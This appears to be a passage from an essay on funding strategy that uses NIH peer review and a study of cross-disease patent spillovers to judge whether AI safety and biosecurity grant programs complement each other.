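*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to an applicant's gave harsher scores. A biosecurity officer might therefore reject a decent AI project because its biology is slightly naive. Li worried that reviewers who favor their own kind of research could discourage newcomers, which matters in a field as small as AI safety.

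### Research on one disease that helps with another

The NIH resembles a funder with many programs, because most of its 27 institutes and centers deal with a disease or a part of the body. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often NIH research on one disease led to patents for another. The study linked 153,076 grants, made from 1980 to 2005, to the scientific papers that acknowledged them, and then to patents that cited those papers or similar ones.

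Promising research areas attract both public grants and companies, so a simple comparison of grants and patents would have been misleading. Azoulay and colleagues instead used an element of luck in how the NIH awards grants. Each institute funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out, so projects just above the cutoff are much like those just below. Suppose that a research area has five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million. By chance, the area should receive half of the total, or $5 million. If three applications succeed, it gets $6 million, a windfall of $1 million. The researchers tested whether areas with larger windfalls later produced more patents.

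They estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led companies to obtain 2.7 more patents:

| Effect of an extra $10 million | Using windfalls | Using all differences in funding |
|---|---|---|
| All related patents | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Patents for the same disease | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Patents for other diseases | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The researchers estimated each row separately, so the last two rows do not add up to the first. The windfall estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for patents on other diseases runs from about 0.1 to 4.3. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that more than half of the patents were for other diseases, while the second method gives a share slightly below half, so "about half" seems a fair summary.

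If biosecurity grants were like medical research, a large part of their value might appear in AI safety or somewhere else entirely.

But benefits to other causes are not enough to make two programs complements. Suppose a cancer program does 14 units of good for cancer patients and 22 for people with other diseases, whether or not the same funder has programs for those diseases. Its value alone is 36. Adding a diabetes program worth 20 brings the total to 56, and the formula gives 56 − 36 − 20 + 0 = 0. The result is zero because the cancer program's benefits to other patients don't depend on the diabetes program.

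The patents also went to companies, which could use the research without being part of the NIH because anyone could read it. An AI funder can learn from published biosecurity research in the same way, whoever paid for it. The economic theory of shared resources would justify a joint funder only for knowledge that doesn't spread so easily.

Research probably spills over less between biosecurity and AI safety than between diseases. A study of how cells divide may be useful for both cancer and aging, but AI safety and virology have no such common foundation. Biosecurity researchers also keep some dangerous findings secret, so AI researchers can't build on all of their work. And spillovers can be too slow for an AI funder that expects dangerous systems within a few years. Only about 20% of the NIH grants from the early 1980s had produced research cited in a patent within ten years, though grants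 from the early 1990s were on track for almost 40%.

The NIH's review system may be a more useful model. About 180 standing committees, each covering a scientific topic, score applications for several institutes, and each institute then funds grants from its own budget. Coefficient Giving could similarly have one panel of biologists score proposals for both its AI and biosecurity funds. The AI fund would then get biological advice routinely, without a grantmaker having to know when to ask for it.

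A report commissioned by the NIH in 2000 warned that committees like these made some of the best research proposals compete with each other, because they all went to the same few committees, while weaker subjects had their own committees and an undeserved claim to money. A funder with a few dozen relevant proposals a year would not need such formal committees, but written scores would let it check how often the biologists disagreed with the AI grantmakers and whether the disagreement changed a grant.
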